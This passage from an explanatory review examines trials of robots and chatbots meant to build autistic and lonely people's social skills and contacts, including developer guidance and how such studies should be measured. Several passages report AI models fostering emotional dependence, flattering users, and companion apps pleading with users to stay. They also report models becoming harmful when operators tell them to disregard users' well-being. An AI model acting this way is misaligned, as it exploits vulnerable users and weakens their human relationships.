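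The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026) notes, despite its headline, that neither trial had an untreated group. Children of four and five learn a lot in a few months anyway, so both groups could have improved equally even if neither treatment did much. A human mediator also sat in on the robot sessions in the clinic, so that trial doesn't show that a robot would work without one. In the second trial, the children were better at imitating when they faced the robot than when they faced a person, so skills practised with a robot may not fully carry over to people.

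A trial with three groups can test both whether sessions with a robot help and how they compare with sessions with a human therapist. *Robot-assisted therapy improves communication in autistic children* (Hedrih, 2025) describes one in which children who worked with a robot improved more in communication and social interaction than either a control group or children who had similar sessions with a human therapist. The robots did better in this trial than in David's trials. More trials should use this design and add a test with an unfamiliar person some months later.

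### Practising with a language model

Autistic teenagers and adults have fewer services than children do, and a chatbot is much cheaper to provide than a robot. Noora, a chatbot coach built at Stanford, trains one skill: responding supportively when someone mentions a feeling. For example, it might tell the user that work has been very stressful. The user says whether the remark is positive, negative or neutral, then types or speaks a reply. Noora tells the user whether the reply was supportive, showing confetti for a good one and suggesting an alternative to a poor one.

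*Stanford scientists' AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show* (Dolan, 2026) describes two studies of Noora that tested the skill with people. In the first, Lynn Kern Koegel and colleagues randomly assigned 30 autistic people aged 11 to 35 to start using Noora or to join a waiting list. The Noora group was to do ten exchanges a day, five days a week, for four weeks. Each participant had a 20-minute video conversation with a human partner before and after the four weeks, and independent raters scored the participant's replies.

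In the Noora group, the share of suitably empathetic replies rose from about 17% to 51%, while it hardly changed in the waiting-list group. This is the clearest evidence that social skills practised with a chatbot carry over to people. But the study compared Noora only with a waiting list, so practice with a friend or a therapist might work better.

In the second study, three hospital interns aged 19 to 22 used Noora before or after their shifts. They started at different times, so if each improved only after starting, a hospital-wide change would be an unlikely explanation. Job coaches mentioned a mistake or said they felt overwhelmed, without announcing a test, and recorded how the interns responded. One intern went from about 50% empathetic replies to between 75% and 100%. Another started at about 29% and also improved. The third improved markedly once he could dictate his replies, and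 eventually reached 90%. This was a more realistic test than an arranged video call because the remarks sounded like ordinary talk at work, but there were only three interns, and the coaches may have known when each had started using Noora.

Both studies tested almost exactly what Noora teaches. Someone who has practised two hundred replies to emotional remarks gives better replies when a person makes such remarks. The studies don't show whether colleagues are then more likely to invite him to lunch. Stanford has registered a wider trial, *Using AI to Improve Social Communication in Individuals with Autism*, with 540 planned participants. Two groups of 270 could reliably detect an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation, far smaller than the first trial could.

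Noora also offers unusually little company. People wrote or checked its scenarios in advance, and it doesn't hold open-ended conversations. Koegel told Dolan that it was "not designed to be a 'friend' replacement". Ten short exchanges a day carry little risk of displacing contact with people, but the risk is greater with a companion app that offers endless rehearsal.

Most newer language-model coaches have not been tested in live conversations between people. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) reports that brief coaching helped members of the public support a conversation partner with a problem such as losing a job. They became better at encouraging the partner to say more, and less likely to give unsolicited advice or turn the conversation to themselves. The partners were language models, so the study shows that people can learn to write supportive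 messages to a machine. It did not test whether they could do the same for a friend who is crying or who has already told the story three times.

### Which skills are worth teaching?

Many autistic people object to the behaviours this training targets. A therapist who rewards eye contact is rewarding a child for looking non-autistic. Eye contact may take the child a good deal of effort, and some people listen better when they look away. A child who learns to hide discomfort can score higher on every measure in a trial. David's first trial used smiling and eye contact to measure engagement, so a child who listened intently while looking at the floor would have counted as less engaged.

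Autism Answers Back's *Noora* makes a similar objection to the Stanford coach. It criticises the headline of Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (2025), which implies that autistic people lack empathy. The blog argues that the headline mistakes a particular set of non-autistic conversational signals for empathy, and objects that only autistic people are trained. This fits the double empathy theory, which holds that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, so the fault doesn't lie with one group alone.

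The study of the general public supports part of this. How empathetic people were by nature was unrelated to how well they expressed empathy, so a clumsy reply is poor evidence that someone doesn't care, and the headline is misleading. The training can still be useful, because a colleague who hears only the clumsy reply can't see the concern behind it.

Ramnauth and colleagues explain that therapists often start with eye contact because they believe more complex social behaviour depends on it. This argument is stronger for joint attention, because a child who doesn't notice what his mother is looking at will miss much of what she is talking about, whether or not he meets her eyes. But a month-long study can't confirm that simple skills lead to harder ones. Trials would have to follow children long enough to see whether those who gained in joint attention also came to talk and play more with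 other people.

Noora's developers reply instead that Noora isn't meant to cure or change anyone, that autistic ways of communicating are valid, and that the program is for people who have asked for help with other people's expectations. Autistic adults can lose jobs over small talk, and someone who wants to keep a job may reasonably decide to learn it. This seems to me a good answer for an adult who signs up. It works less well for a six-year-old, whose parents and therapist choose which skill to practise, so the case for teaching that skill needs to rest on what the child gains from it.

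Not all autistic people reject the technology. Frenkel and colleagues showed 40 autistic adults, 40 professionals and 43 caregivers videos of two versions of an emotion-training programme, one led by the robot Pepper and the other by a character on a tablet. On average, participants rated the tablet 71 out of 100 and the robot 62, and the autistic adults' ratings didn't differ significantly from the others'. The most common worry about the robot was the effort of using it in therapy (32%). Ethical concerns were less common (15%). The survey covered how people felt about these two ways of delivering the training, but not whether children should have it.

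Critics of the usual targets tend to prefer outcomes such as independence, quality of life, and taking part in things one cares about. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum*, and warn that developers pay too little attention to autistic people's priorities. *From chat to change*, a proposed framework for chatbots, makes autonomy and everyday living the goals and conversation a means to them.

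Researchers can also measure friendship, which matters to many people. *A single blind active control randomized controlled trial* compared drama-based groups for autistic young people with a comparison group that did other activities. It measured whether peers liked the participants and whether friendships were mutual, meaning that each person named the other as a friend. The drama groups did better on both, including at a later follow-up. Parents' ratings of social skills didn't differ between the groups, but they varied with which group the parents believed their child was in. A robot or chatbot trial could use the same outcomes.

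A machine could also train non-autistic people to communicate better with autistic partners, as the language-model coach described in *NeuroWise* (2026) is meant to do. Users of a basic version slipped back towards seeing autism as a deficit, and users of the full coach didn't. This result concerns attitudes, and a better test would be whether autistic people find the coached users easier to talk to.

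Suppose that after a term of practice, Leo still doesn't look at anyone, but he has learned to ask the boy next to him which football cards he needs, and the two now swap cards every break. The programme failed if judged by eye contact, but Leo would probably say it worked, so researchers running a trial should ask him.

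## Can a chatbot get people to contact someone else?

People who know how to talk to others may still not contact anyone. A chatbot is well placed to suggest it, because it is often open on the phone when its user feels lonely. Some evidence suggests that practical help gets people to write to a friend they have lost touch with or refer themselves for therapy. Much less is known about whether ordinary assistants such as ChatGPT have this effect, because most research has looked at the chatbot's replies rather than what the user does next.

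### From a line of advice to an introduction

Suppose Malcolm tells a chatbot that he feels cut off. He hasn't rung his brother Alan since they argued over their mother's house. The table lists six kinds of help the chatbot could offer, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of help | What the chatbot does | What Malcolm still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Tells him it might help to talk to someone | Think of a person, find the words and get in touch |
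| Choosing and drafting | Asks whom he misses and suggests two lines to Alan | Send them |
| Rehearsal | Plays Alan, so that Malcolm can practise bringing up the house | Ring Alan |
| Arranging | Proposes Thursday evening to Alan and puts the call in the calendar | Take the call |
| Follow-up | Asks on Friday how it went and, if Alan didn't answer, whom else he might try | Try again |
| Introduction | Puts him in touch with someone nearby who also wants a chess partner | Get to know a stranger |

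Advice is weak because Malcolm has to get through several steps before he is talking to anyone, and he can give up at each one. Say that 100 people in his position get the advice. If 60 of them think of someone, a quarter of those write, two-thirds of the writers get a reply and half of those go on to meet, five people end up seeing a friend:

100 × 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.67 × 0.5 ≈ 5

Better advice might get all 100 to think of someone, and then about eight would meet. Help that doubled the share who write would lead to ten meeting. These numbers are invented, but a developer with real ones could see where users give up and work on that step.

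Stronger help also requires more access and more care. To arrange the call, the chatbot needs access to Malcolm's contacts and calendar, and it has to write to Alan, who never agreed to deal with it. An operator that introduces strangers has to check who they are, because lonely people are obvious targets for fraud. If the chatbot drafts the message, Alan may not be touched by two lines that don't sound like his brother, which is also a risk with suggested replies. The chatbot could instead ask Malcolm what he would most like Alan to know.

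### Does anyone make contact?

The psychologists Lara Aknin and Gillian Sandstrom studied a similar question in 2024, without AI. They had people think of an old friend they had lost touch with and wanted to contact, made sure they had the friend's contact details, and gave them time to write and send a message. Fewer than a third sent one. In a later experiment, people first practiced by messaging current friends, and about half then wrote to the old friend.

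This suggests that finding the words isn't the main obstacle, so a chatbot that only drafts messages may not help much. It might do better to suggest that Malcolm text Joan about the next card evening and write to Alan right afterwards. But Aknin and Sandstrom's warm-up used real friends, and rehearsing with a chatbot may not have the same effect.

A chatbot has also been linked to more people seeking professional help. In 2024, researchers from the company Limbic and their colleagues reported that referrals to the National Health Service's talking therapies in England rose by 15% at services that used its self-referral chatbot and by 6% at similar services that didn't. The study covered 129,400 patients but didn't randomly assign services to use the chatbot, so services that were already improving may have been quicker to adopt it. Most of the chatbot's users had also come looking for a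 therapist, while Malcolm only wanted someone to talk to.

There is less evidence for general chatbots. Health services often start people on the lightest treatment and step them up if it doesn't work. *General-Purpose LLM Chatbots as Informal Step-0 Support* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2025) treats everyday chatbots as an informal step before the lightest treatment and reviews how using them relates to people's connections with each other. Wei, Xie and colleagues last searched in June 2025 and found eight studies they could combine among 5,302 records. None of the eight measured whether users sought help, intended to seek it, or moved from the chatbot to a person. The Journal of Medical Internet Research stopped considering the paper in May 2026.

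The main positive result in Wei and colleagues' review also calls for caution, because it depended heavily on individual studies. Across four experiments with 174 participants, chatbots improved outcomes such as loneliness and perceived support by 1.29 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group past about 90% of the others. Wei and colleagues attribute this result to structured, purpose-built systems rather than everyday use. The two largest trials comparing more chatbot use with less had results in the opposite direction, and four surveys with 3,325 people showed no clear link between chatbot use and connection.

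Introductions to strangers have better support, although the best trial didn't use AI to make them. In the trial with first-term students, where only texting a fellow student reduced loneliness, the researchers chose the pairs and asked them to write every day. This spared the students the difficulty of finding someone and deciding whether to bother them. A chatbot could do the same for people who ask for it, but housebound widowers paired with each other might be less likely than new students to keep writing.

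### A companion as a temporary bridge

Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose AI companions with a fixed lifespan, a design that combines several of these kinds of help. They started from about 800 Reddit posts by people who had lost or left an AI companion. When a company's decision changed or removed a companion, users often kept trying to restore it, and some described themselves as addicted. People who ended the relationship themselves were more likely to move on. The researchers concluded that users should have a say in how a companion ends.

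Their mock-up screens show a companion in the form of a cloud, which people already expect to drift away. The screens come in four sets, and put together in the order a user might meet them, they work like this:

1. The user is nervous about approaching a possible friend at lunch, and the companion offers to practise with her. The screen is labelled "Roleplay mode", the character looks different from the companion, and a button to leave stays visible.
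2. The character disappears, and the companion asks what she learned, what was hard and how she might use it at lunch.
3. The app lists things she has done well with people that month, such as being patient with classmates or starting a difficult conversation.
4. It suggests getting in touch with a friend she hasn't talked to in a while, and opens a box in which to write to that friend.
5. Once she has reached out to a friend despite her anxiety, the app invites her to consider ending the connection. The companion can also propose an ending, and explains that what she practised will "leave with you, not with me".
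6. A ritual shared with other users marks the ending. It acknowledges that the companion mattered, and states that it wasn't real or a substitute for people.

Writing to the friend is the most important step, because the user could complete all the others, feel they had made progress, and still have nobody to spend time with. Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn that even a well-designed ending may just lead people to another AI companion unless the app also directs them towards other people.

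Nobody has yet tested the designs with users. One practical difficulty is tracking what users do away from the app, such as at lunch. The app can count a message sent from its own screen, but otherwise it depends on what the user reports, and a user who is fond of the companion has a reason to report little progress. Another difficulty is that the companion's scheduled farewell could upset someone who isn't ready for it, much as some of the distressed people on Reddit were when they believed their companion had broken up with them.

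In one of the posts, a user describes realising during conversations with a companion that they were transgender. They credited the companion with giving them the confidence to come out and begin transitioning, then chose to end the connection, though it hurt, to spend more of their life offline. One post can't show how often companions help people in this way, particularly as people who drift away from an app without much feeling have little reason to write about it.

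### What developers ask of general assistants

Anthropic reports that companionship and role-play together make up less than 0.5% of conversations with its assistant, Claude. But general assistants have so many users that even a small share is a lot of people, and developers have written down how these assistants should treat a user's relationships.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, has a section called "Respect real-world ties" (OpenAI, 2025). The section requires the assistant to support the user's connection to the wider world, and forbids any relationship with the user that undermines their "capacity or desire" for meaningful human relationships. It has the highest level of authority in the document, so neither users nor companies that build on the model can switch it off.

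In one example, a user writes that their friends never understand them and that they might stop talking to all of them. The approved reply sympathises, warns that cutting everyone off could leave the user lonelier, and asks whether they have thought of telling their friends how they feel. The unacceptable reply agrees that people let you down and suggests relying on the chatbot.

Another user writes that they are feeling a little lonely tonight. In the approved reply, the chatbot offers to talk about whatever is on their mind or something else and asks what would help most, but doesn't mention any other person. That is reasonable for one bad evening, but Ruth could get the same reply every night for a year with no mention of Joan. The guidance is mostly about not harming relationships and requires little that would count as facilitation.

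In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the aim is for models to use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the old and new versions similar in philosophy and in practice. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. The 2025 example about giving up on friends has the same weakness, because it would be much harder to answer someone whose friends really do mock them.

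The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* similarly allows Claude to give emotional support to someone who relies on it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Anthropic also wants people to return to Claude only because it does them good, as they would to a good friend. Like OpenAI's guidance, the document does not specify how far the model should go beyond a kind remark.

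Both companies have also built some of this into their products. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that ChatGPT's training since October 2025 is meant to make it recognise when someone treats it as their main emotional support and encourage contact with people offline. If a user says they prefer talking to ChatGPT over humans, it should thank them and gently affirm the value of human connection, according to Platformer. On Claude's website, Anthropic runs a small separate model that scans conversations for signs of suicide risk and directs the user to human support. These are all advice, the weakest of the six kinds of help.

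### Do the models follow the guidance?

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in the company's own tests of the October 2025 changes, replies that didn't meet its standards for sensitive conversations fell by 65–80%. The figure covers self-harm and psychosis as well as reliance on the chatbot. The reduction is relative, so if 10 in every 100 replies fell short before, between 2 and 3.5 still would. OpenAI has since made emotional reliance part of its standard safety tests for new models. It also acknowledges that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" in the October 2026 version, as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

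Outside tests have had less favorable results. In 2025, researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, published INTIMA, a benchmark of 368 messages of the kind that people write to AI companions. Each reply is classified as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or neutral. All four models tested (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4) reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained a boundary.

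HumaneBench, released the same year by the group Building Humane Technology, tests how easily such behaviour changes. It scored about fifteen models' replies to 800 scenarios on several principles, including whether the replies fostered healthy relationships. The models did better when instructed to put users' well-being first, but about two-thirds became actively harmful when instructed to disregard it. A companion app's operator writes instructions that its users never see, so a model that behaves well in its developer's own chatbot may not do so in someone else's product. Both benchmarks tested models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

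A benchmark can show that a chatbot mentioned Malcolm's brother tactfully, but even a perfect score wouldn't show whether Malcolm rang him, or whether the mention made him more likely to ring than a reply about football would have. To find that out, a developer could randomly assign users who mention feeling lonely to different replies, and ask them two weeks later whom they have spoken to.

### When people don't want the push

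Advice to talk to someone else can feel like a dismissal. Malcolm has finally told a chatbot how he feels, and it recommends that he tell somebody else. The 2025 version of OpenAI's guidance lists unacceptable replies to a user who admits to thinking of suicide, one of which opens by explaining that the chatbot isn't a therapist and encouraging the user to find one. The approved reply also mentions other people and a crisis line, but it first responds to what the user has said.

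Anthropic reached a similar view about fixed rules. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the company gives "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as an example of a rule that can backfire. Anthropic worries that a model trained to follow the rule even when it doesn't help the person might learn, more generally, to put protecting itself ahead of people's needs.

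If a chatbot waits until Malcolm feels heard before suggesting he contact someone, he may no longer feel the need to ring his brother Alan. The chatbot could instead mention Alan early, as part of showing interest, for example by asking whether Alan knows how things have been. Researchers could find the best moment by randomly varying when the chatbot brings up the other person.

A more serious objection is that some people have nobody safe to contact. Some of the Reddit users described their companion as the only place where they could explore their gender identity, sexuality or mental health problems. A gay teenager who followed a chatbot's suggestion to talk to his parents could be thrown out of his home, and a woman with a controlling husband may have lost touch with her friends because of him. Poonsiriwong and colleagues don't propose taking away what may be someone's only support, and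 they accept that some users lack the social conditions they would need to move on to people.

A chatbot can reduce the danger by asking before it suggests anyone. "Is there someone you'd feel safe telling?" lets the user answer no, whereas "Have you talked to your family?" implies that the family would listen. If the answer is no, help with contacting people the user already knows is useless, and it becomes more valuable to introduce the user to a support group of people in the same position, or a helpline whose staff have heard similar problems before. The operator needs to vet these services, because a user who has nobody else is less likely to get a warning from a friend if something goes wrong.

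The last objection is that a system that presses people to socialise overrides their choice. Someone may like living quietly and enjoy an hour with a chatbot as others enjoy a novel. Poonsiriwong and colleagues concede that it is an open question whether their bridge respects people who prefer AI relationships. The 2026 Model Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs, "risking paternalism or worse".

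One reply is that the alternative isn't neutral, since a companion app that answers goodbye with a plea to stay is also pushing its user, in a direction that suits the app's owner. Another is that a chatbot can change what people prefer. Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot may have done this when it left people less satisfied with their dealings with others. If Malcolm prefers the chatbot to Alan partly because months of flattery have made Alan seem like hard work, his preference is weaker evidence of what he would choose with a clear head. The 2025 Model Spec allows for this by protecting a user's desire for human relationships as well as their capacity for them.

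However, this argument can justify too much, since almost any refusal could be blamed on the chatbot's influence. A workable limit is for the chatbot to help with wishes the user has expressed and to accept a refusal. Similarly, the 2026 guidance allows a model to raise things the user may have overlooked, such as that they might regret an angry email, but not to treat its prediction of what they would decide as their actual decision. If Malcolm has mentioned twice that he misses his brother, the chatbot can remind him of it and offer to help. If he replies that he doesn't want to discuss him, it should drop the subject that night.

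It is harder to know whether the chatbot should bring Alan up again a month later. A good friend probably would, but the reminder could also feel like a sales tactic. A developer could ask users when they sign up, rather than when they are feeling lonely, whether they want reminders about people they have lost touch with and how often. Malcolm could then turn the reminders off without having to justify it to the chatbot.

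## How should success be measured?

If Malcolm rings his brother Alan after a chatbot's reminder, researchers could ask Malcolm how lonely he feels, count the brothers' calls over the next few months, record how they talk to each other, or ask Alan whether he was glad to hear from him. These measures could give very different results. Malcolm may feel less lonely after one call and never ring again, or he may ring every Sunday while Alan dreads the calls.

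Most evaluations of companion robots and chatbots have relied on how the user feels, which doesn't show whether the user has more contact with other people.

### Six kinds of outcome

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings | Questionnaires such as the UCLA Loneliness Scale (20 to 80) | Whether the user sees anyone |
| Closeness | The user picks a picture of two overlapping circles (1 to 7) | Whether the other person feels as close |
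| Contact | Network questionnaires, daily reports, call records, visitors' books | Whether anyone enjoyed it |
| Conduct in conversation | Counts of turns, interruptions and glances in a recording | What happens after the session |
| Skills | A test with a person, ideally an unfamiliar one | Whether the skill leads to friendships |
| The other person's report | The same questions, put to the friend, partner or colleague | People the user never contacted |

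Researchers usually measure feelings of loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Its third version has 20 questions with answers from 1 (never) to 4 (always). *Combined effects of loneliness and inflammation on depression in people with HIV* gives two example questions, about how often other people seem to be "around you but not with you" and how often one's relationships seem to lack meaning. A person could answer "always" to the first while eating with eight other people. No question contains the word "lonely", and a score of 44 or more indicates high loneliness.

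The same person can count as lonely on one questionnaire and not on another. Everyone in the trial of the talking robot BOCCO emo had scored as lonely on a three-question version of a loneliness scale, but their average on the full version was only about 40.

Closeness is quicker to measure. Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2015), in *Measuring the Closeness of Relationships*, tested the overlapping-circles scale on 772 adults. It takes under a minute to complete, and its results correlated at 0.85 with an index built from six other closeness scales. Researchers need to specify whose closeness they are measuring, because several studies in Weisswange and colleagues' review counted people's closeness to the robot, rather than to each other, as a success.

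The Lubben Social Network Scale measures social contact with three questions about relatives and the same three about friends. According to *Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, the questions cover how many people the person sees or hears from at least once a month, could ask for help, and could talk to about private matters. Each answer scores from 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more). *Social factors and the prevalence of social isolation* treats a total below 12 out of 30 as a sign of isolation. That is an average of less than 2 points per question, where 2 points means two people.

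The Lubben scale is good for finding isolated people, but it counts people, not visits. If an app got Joan to visit Ruth every week instead of once a month, Ruth's answer about monthly contact would stay the same.

Murayama and Takase asked the BOCCO emo participants how often they met or phoned friends and relatives, then converted the answers into contacts per month. The answer choices jumped from "once a week" to "2–3 times a week", so one extra visit could go unrecorded or count for more than one. Zhao and colleagues instead used eleven daily surveys to ask participants how many people they had interacted with and how long they had socialised. People probably remember yesterday better than last month. Call records don't depend on memory, but they leave out face-to-face conversations and don't distinguish friendly calls from arguments.

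Measures of how people interact need similar care. Weisswange and colleagues criticise studies for assuming that more of some interaction is good without linking it to an outcome for the group. Participation balance and interruptions are both examples. Old friends, for instance, may interrupt each other constantly and enjoy it.

The other person's report can reveal that Alan dreads the calls, and it takes little effort to collect. *Greater Social Interest Between Autistic and Non-autistic Conversation Partners* describes a study in which both people in a conversation, one autistic and one not, rated their closeness by picking a pair of circles and answering two questions.

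### What the trials measured

The table sorts some of the main trials described so far by what they measured.

| Trial | Feelings | Contact outside the sessions | Other outcomes | Other person's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – | No |
| Fréget and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – | No |
| Fang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – | No |
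| Guingrich and Graziano | Yes | No | Self-rated social competence | No |
| Murayama and Takase | Yes | Yes | – | No |
| Inoue and colleagues | Symptoms, rated by staff | No | – | No |
| Vowels and colleagues | Yes | No | – | No |
| Scassellati and colleagues | No | No | Skills, gaze | Caregivers |
| Jiang and colleagues | Closeness | No | Conduct | Both partners, same day |
| Traeger and colleagues | Yes | No | Conduct | Whole group, same day |
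| Neto and colleagues | Yes, and closeness | No | Conduct | Whole group, same day |
| Córdova and colleagues | Yes | No | Decisions, conduct | Whole group, same day |

Nearly all of these trials measured feelings. Five measured contact with other people, and four of those studied ordinary chatbots, which aren't designed to bring people together. Murayama and Takase's was the only one of the eight trials of robots and special-purpose chatbots to measure contact. Researchers have therefore studied whether AI replaces human contact more carefully than whether it encourages it.

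The studies include the other person's view only when that person was already taking part. No trial in the table that gave a system to adults in their ordinary lives asked their friends or relatives what had changed. The ElliQ trial registered by Baycrest planned to, but its registry entry gives no results. The experiments that asked everyone did so right after one session. A message a month later, asking whether people had been in touch with anyone from their group, would have measured contact with almost no extra work.

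Reviews of this research also rarely mention contact. *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* covers nine studies, most of which used a version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The other measures it lists include depression and attachment to pets, but none is a count of contact. Contact isn't among the seven outcome areas in Kim and Jeon's analysis of care-robot trials either.

*AI-Based Social Connection Interventions of Emerging Categories of Support for Older Adults*, a review of 47 articles, also found that loneliness was the most commonly measured outcome. Twelve studies found that loneliness or perceived isolation fell, and eight had null or mixed results. The review's category for observable behaviour combines "interaction and engagement", so it could include both a longer session with a robot and a longer visit from a daughter.

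### Why a good result may be wrong

People know whether they are living with a robot, so trials of these robots can't blind their participants. Kim and Jeon rated none of the 34 randomised trials they reviewed as having a low risk of bias, and the lack of blinding was the most consistent problem. *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* explains that patients who know they are being treated may report an improvement because they expect one, or because it would seem impolite not to. In the BOCCO emo trial, participants filled in the questionnaires themselves, and the researchers asked them to be honest. But they received the questionnaires when staff from SECOM, one of the companies providing the service, came to set up and collect the robot, so some may still have wanted to please.

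This bias could be larger than the effects researchers are looking for. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites a review in which patients who knew their treatment exaggerated its effect by 0.56 standard deviations. On a loneliness scale with a standard deviation of 10, that would be 5.6 points, nearly twice the 3.1-point benefit found for BOCCO emo.

However, the 0.56 comes from medical trials, including trials of acupuncture, and other analyses have reached different results. *The impact of blinding on trial results* pooled 3,732 trials with yes-or-no outcomes. The odds ratios of blinded and unblinded trials differed by about 10%, but the 95% confidence interval included no difference. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* concludes that the size and direction of the bias are unpredictable, so researchers can't simply subtract it.

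Researchers can reduce this bias by giving the comparison group something similar. One PARO trial used a plush toy, and Zhao's comparison group gave up AI for a day. Raters who know who had the treatment are another source of bias. In one analysis in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, their ratings made effects look about 0.23 standard deviations larger. Video calls like those in the first trial of the chatbot coach Noora could help, because a rater can judge a conversation between two people without knowing whether one of them practised with a chatbot.

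Using people on a waiting list as the comparison group can make a robot look better than it is, because someone who expects a robot in eight weeks may put off joining a lunch club. A waiting list also limits how long the trial can last. The BOCCO emo comparison group could borrow the robot after four weeks, so from then on the trial had no comparison group without access to it.

Researchers need a comparison group because loneliness often changes without any intervention. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of a well-being app for students, loneliness fell over the term in both groups as students settled in. It fell slightly faster among app users, by about 0.03 in standardised units.

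Interest in a new device also fades. A robot like BOCCO emo is a fresh topic of conversation with friends only once. Nine of Kim and Jeon's 34 trials consisted of a single session, and most of the rest measured outcomes only up to the end of treatment. They recommend following people for 3, 6 and 12 months after treatment ends. Weekly figures also help, because a gap between groups that shrinks each week suggests that novelty is wearing off. In Zhao's trial, the gap in social contact grew over the two weeks.

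Surveys of existing users, like the one behind ElliQ's 95% figure, leave out people who stopped using the system. Satisfaction is a weak measure even in a randomised trial. Of the 34 people who used BOCCO emo and completed the trial, 26 were satisfied with the service, but on average they had no more contact with other people than before.

Drop-out can also make an ineffective product look good. Suppose 100 people with an average loneliness score of 50 receive a robot that has no effect. Twenty of them, who average 60, find it irritating, return it and skip the final survey. The other 80 average 47.5, so the robot group looks 2.5 points less lonely than a comparison group in which nobody left. Comparing each person's final score with their own starting score corrects this error, unless people leave because they are getting lonelier. Continuing to survey people after they return the robot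 is safer.

### How many people does a trial need?

Suppose researchers give half their participants a robot and compare the two groups' average loneliness at the end. The averages would differ a little by chance even if the robot did nothing. The typical size of this chance difference, called the standard error, is:

standard error = standard deviation × √(2 ÷ people per group)

With a 5% test, a difference counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the trial would detect it only half the time, because chance would push the result below the line as often as above it. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, known as 80% power, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. This is the rule behind the smallest detectable effects given earlier for the chatbot trials, and rearranging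 it gives:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The first part of the formula comes to about 15.7. With a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a 7-point difference requires 15.7 × (10 ÷ 7)², or about 32 people per group. Detecting a 3-point difference requires 15.7 × (10 ÷ 3)², or about 175 per group.

| Difference to detect | In standard deviations | People per group |
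|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 0.7 | 32 |
| 5 points | 0.5 | 63 |
| 3 points | 0.3 | 175 |
| 1 point | 0.1 | 1,570 |

Halving the difference a study is designed to detect quadruples the number of people it needs. If participants talk in groups of three, a required sample of 32 per condition means 32 groups, or 96 people.

Murayama and Takase planned for a 7-point difference because an earlier trial of PARO had found one. This required 32 people per group, or 36 allowing for 10% drop-out. They found a difference of 3.1 points. It was still statistically significant because they compared the changes in each person's score, which had a standard deviation of about 5.6 and varied less than the scores themselves. Even so, a trial comparing changes would need about 55 people per group to reliably detect a 3-point difference, and only 34 finished in each. They suggest that the effect was smaller because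 Japanese people tend to suppress negative emotions, or because the participants lived at home. The PARO figure may also have been too high.

Small trials that find a significant benefit tend to overstate it. With 32 people per group and a standard deviation of 10 points, a difference has to be at least 4.9 points to be significant. If a robot really lowers loneliness by 3 points, such a trial will find a significant benefit only about one time in five, and whenever it does, it will overstate the benefit by more than 60%. If journals mostly publish the significant results, the robot will look more effective than it is.

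Most trials of care robots are small. The median trial in Kim and Jeon's review analysed 62 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Only four of the 34 papers had more than 200 participants, and three of those four report on the same group of Australian care home residents. Zhang and Qin describe a two-month study in which 30 older people had a care robot and 30 didn't, and a pilot of the robot LOVOT with 15 people and no comparison group.

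Combining small trials doesn't always produce a reliable estimate. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials of loneliness with 95 people in each group. The average effect was −0.67 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.57 to 1.23, so the true effect could be an implausibly large benefit or a large harm. *Wired for companionship*, an analysis of robots and loneliness, had 1,083 participants across 19 studies, an average of only 57 each. The inclusion criteria for *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* allow studies that only compare people before and after using an agent, so its average can include improvements that would have happened anyway.

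Trials that measure contact need larger samples than trials that measure loneliness because contact varies more. In the BOCCO emo trial, the change in monthly contacts had a standard deviation of about 16. To detect four extra contacts a month (about one a week), a trial would need 15.7 × (16 ÷ 4)², or about 250 people per group.

### A model trial

Suppose researchers want to test the app that offered to write to Joan for Ruth. They recruit people over 70 who live alone and randomly assign them to one of three groups for six months:

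- The facilitating app chats, suggests people to contact, helps write messages and arranges visits.
- The plain app chats just as warmly, but never suggests or arranges contact with anyone.
- The human programme gets the same money per person and spends it on people who arrange calls, lunches and introductions.

Comparing the two apps isolates the effect of facilitation. It also reduces the influence of participants' expectations, because both groups have an app and the researchers needn't tell them which feature is being tested. The human programme shows whether the money would be better spent on people. If the app costs £40 a month and each group has 300 members, the programme has £12,000 a month, which pays for three coordinators at £4,000 each. If each coordinator works 140 hours a month, every participant gets about an hour and twenty minutes of a coordinator's time.

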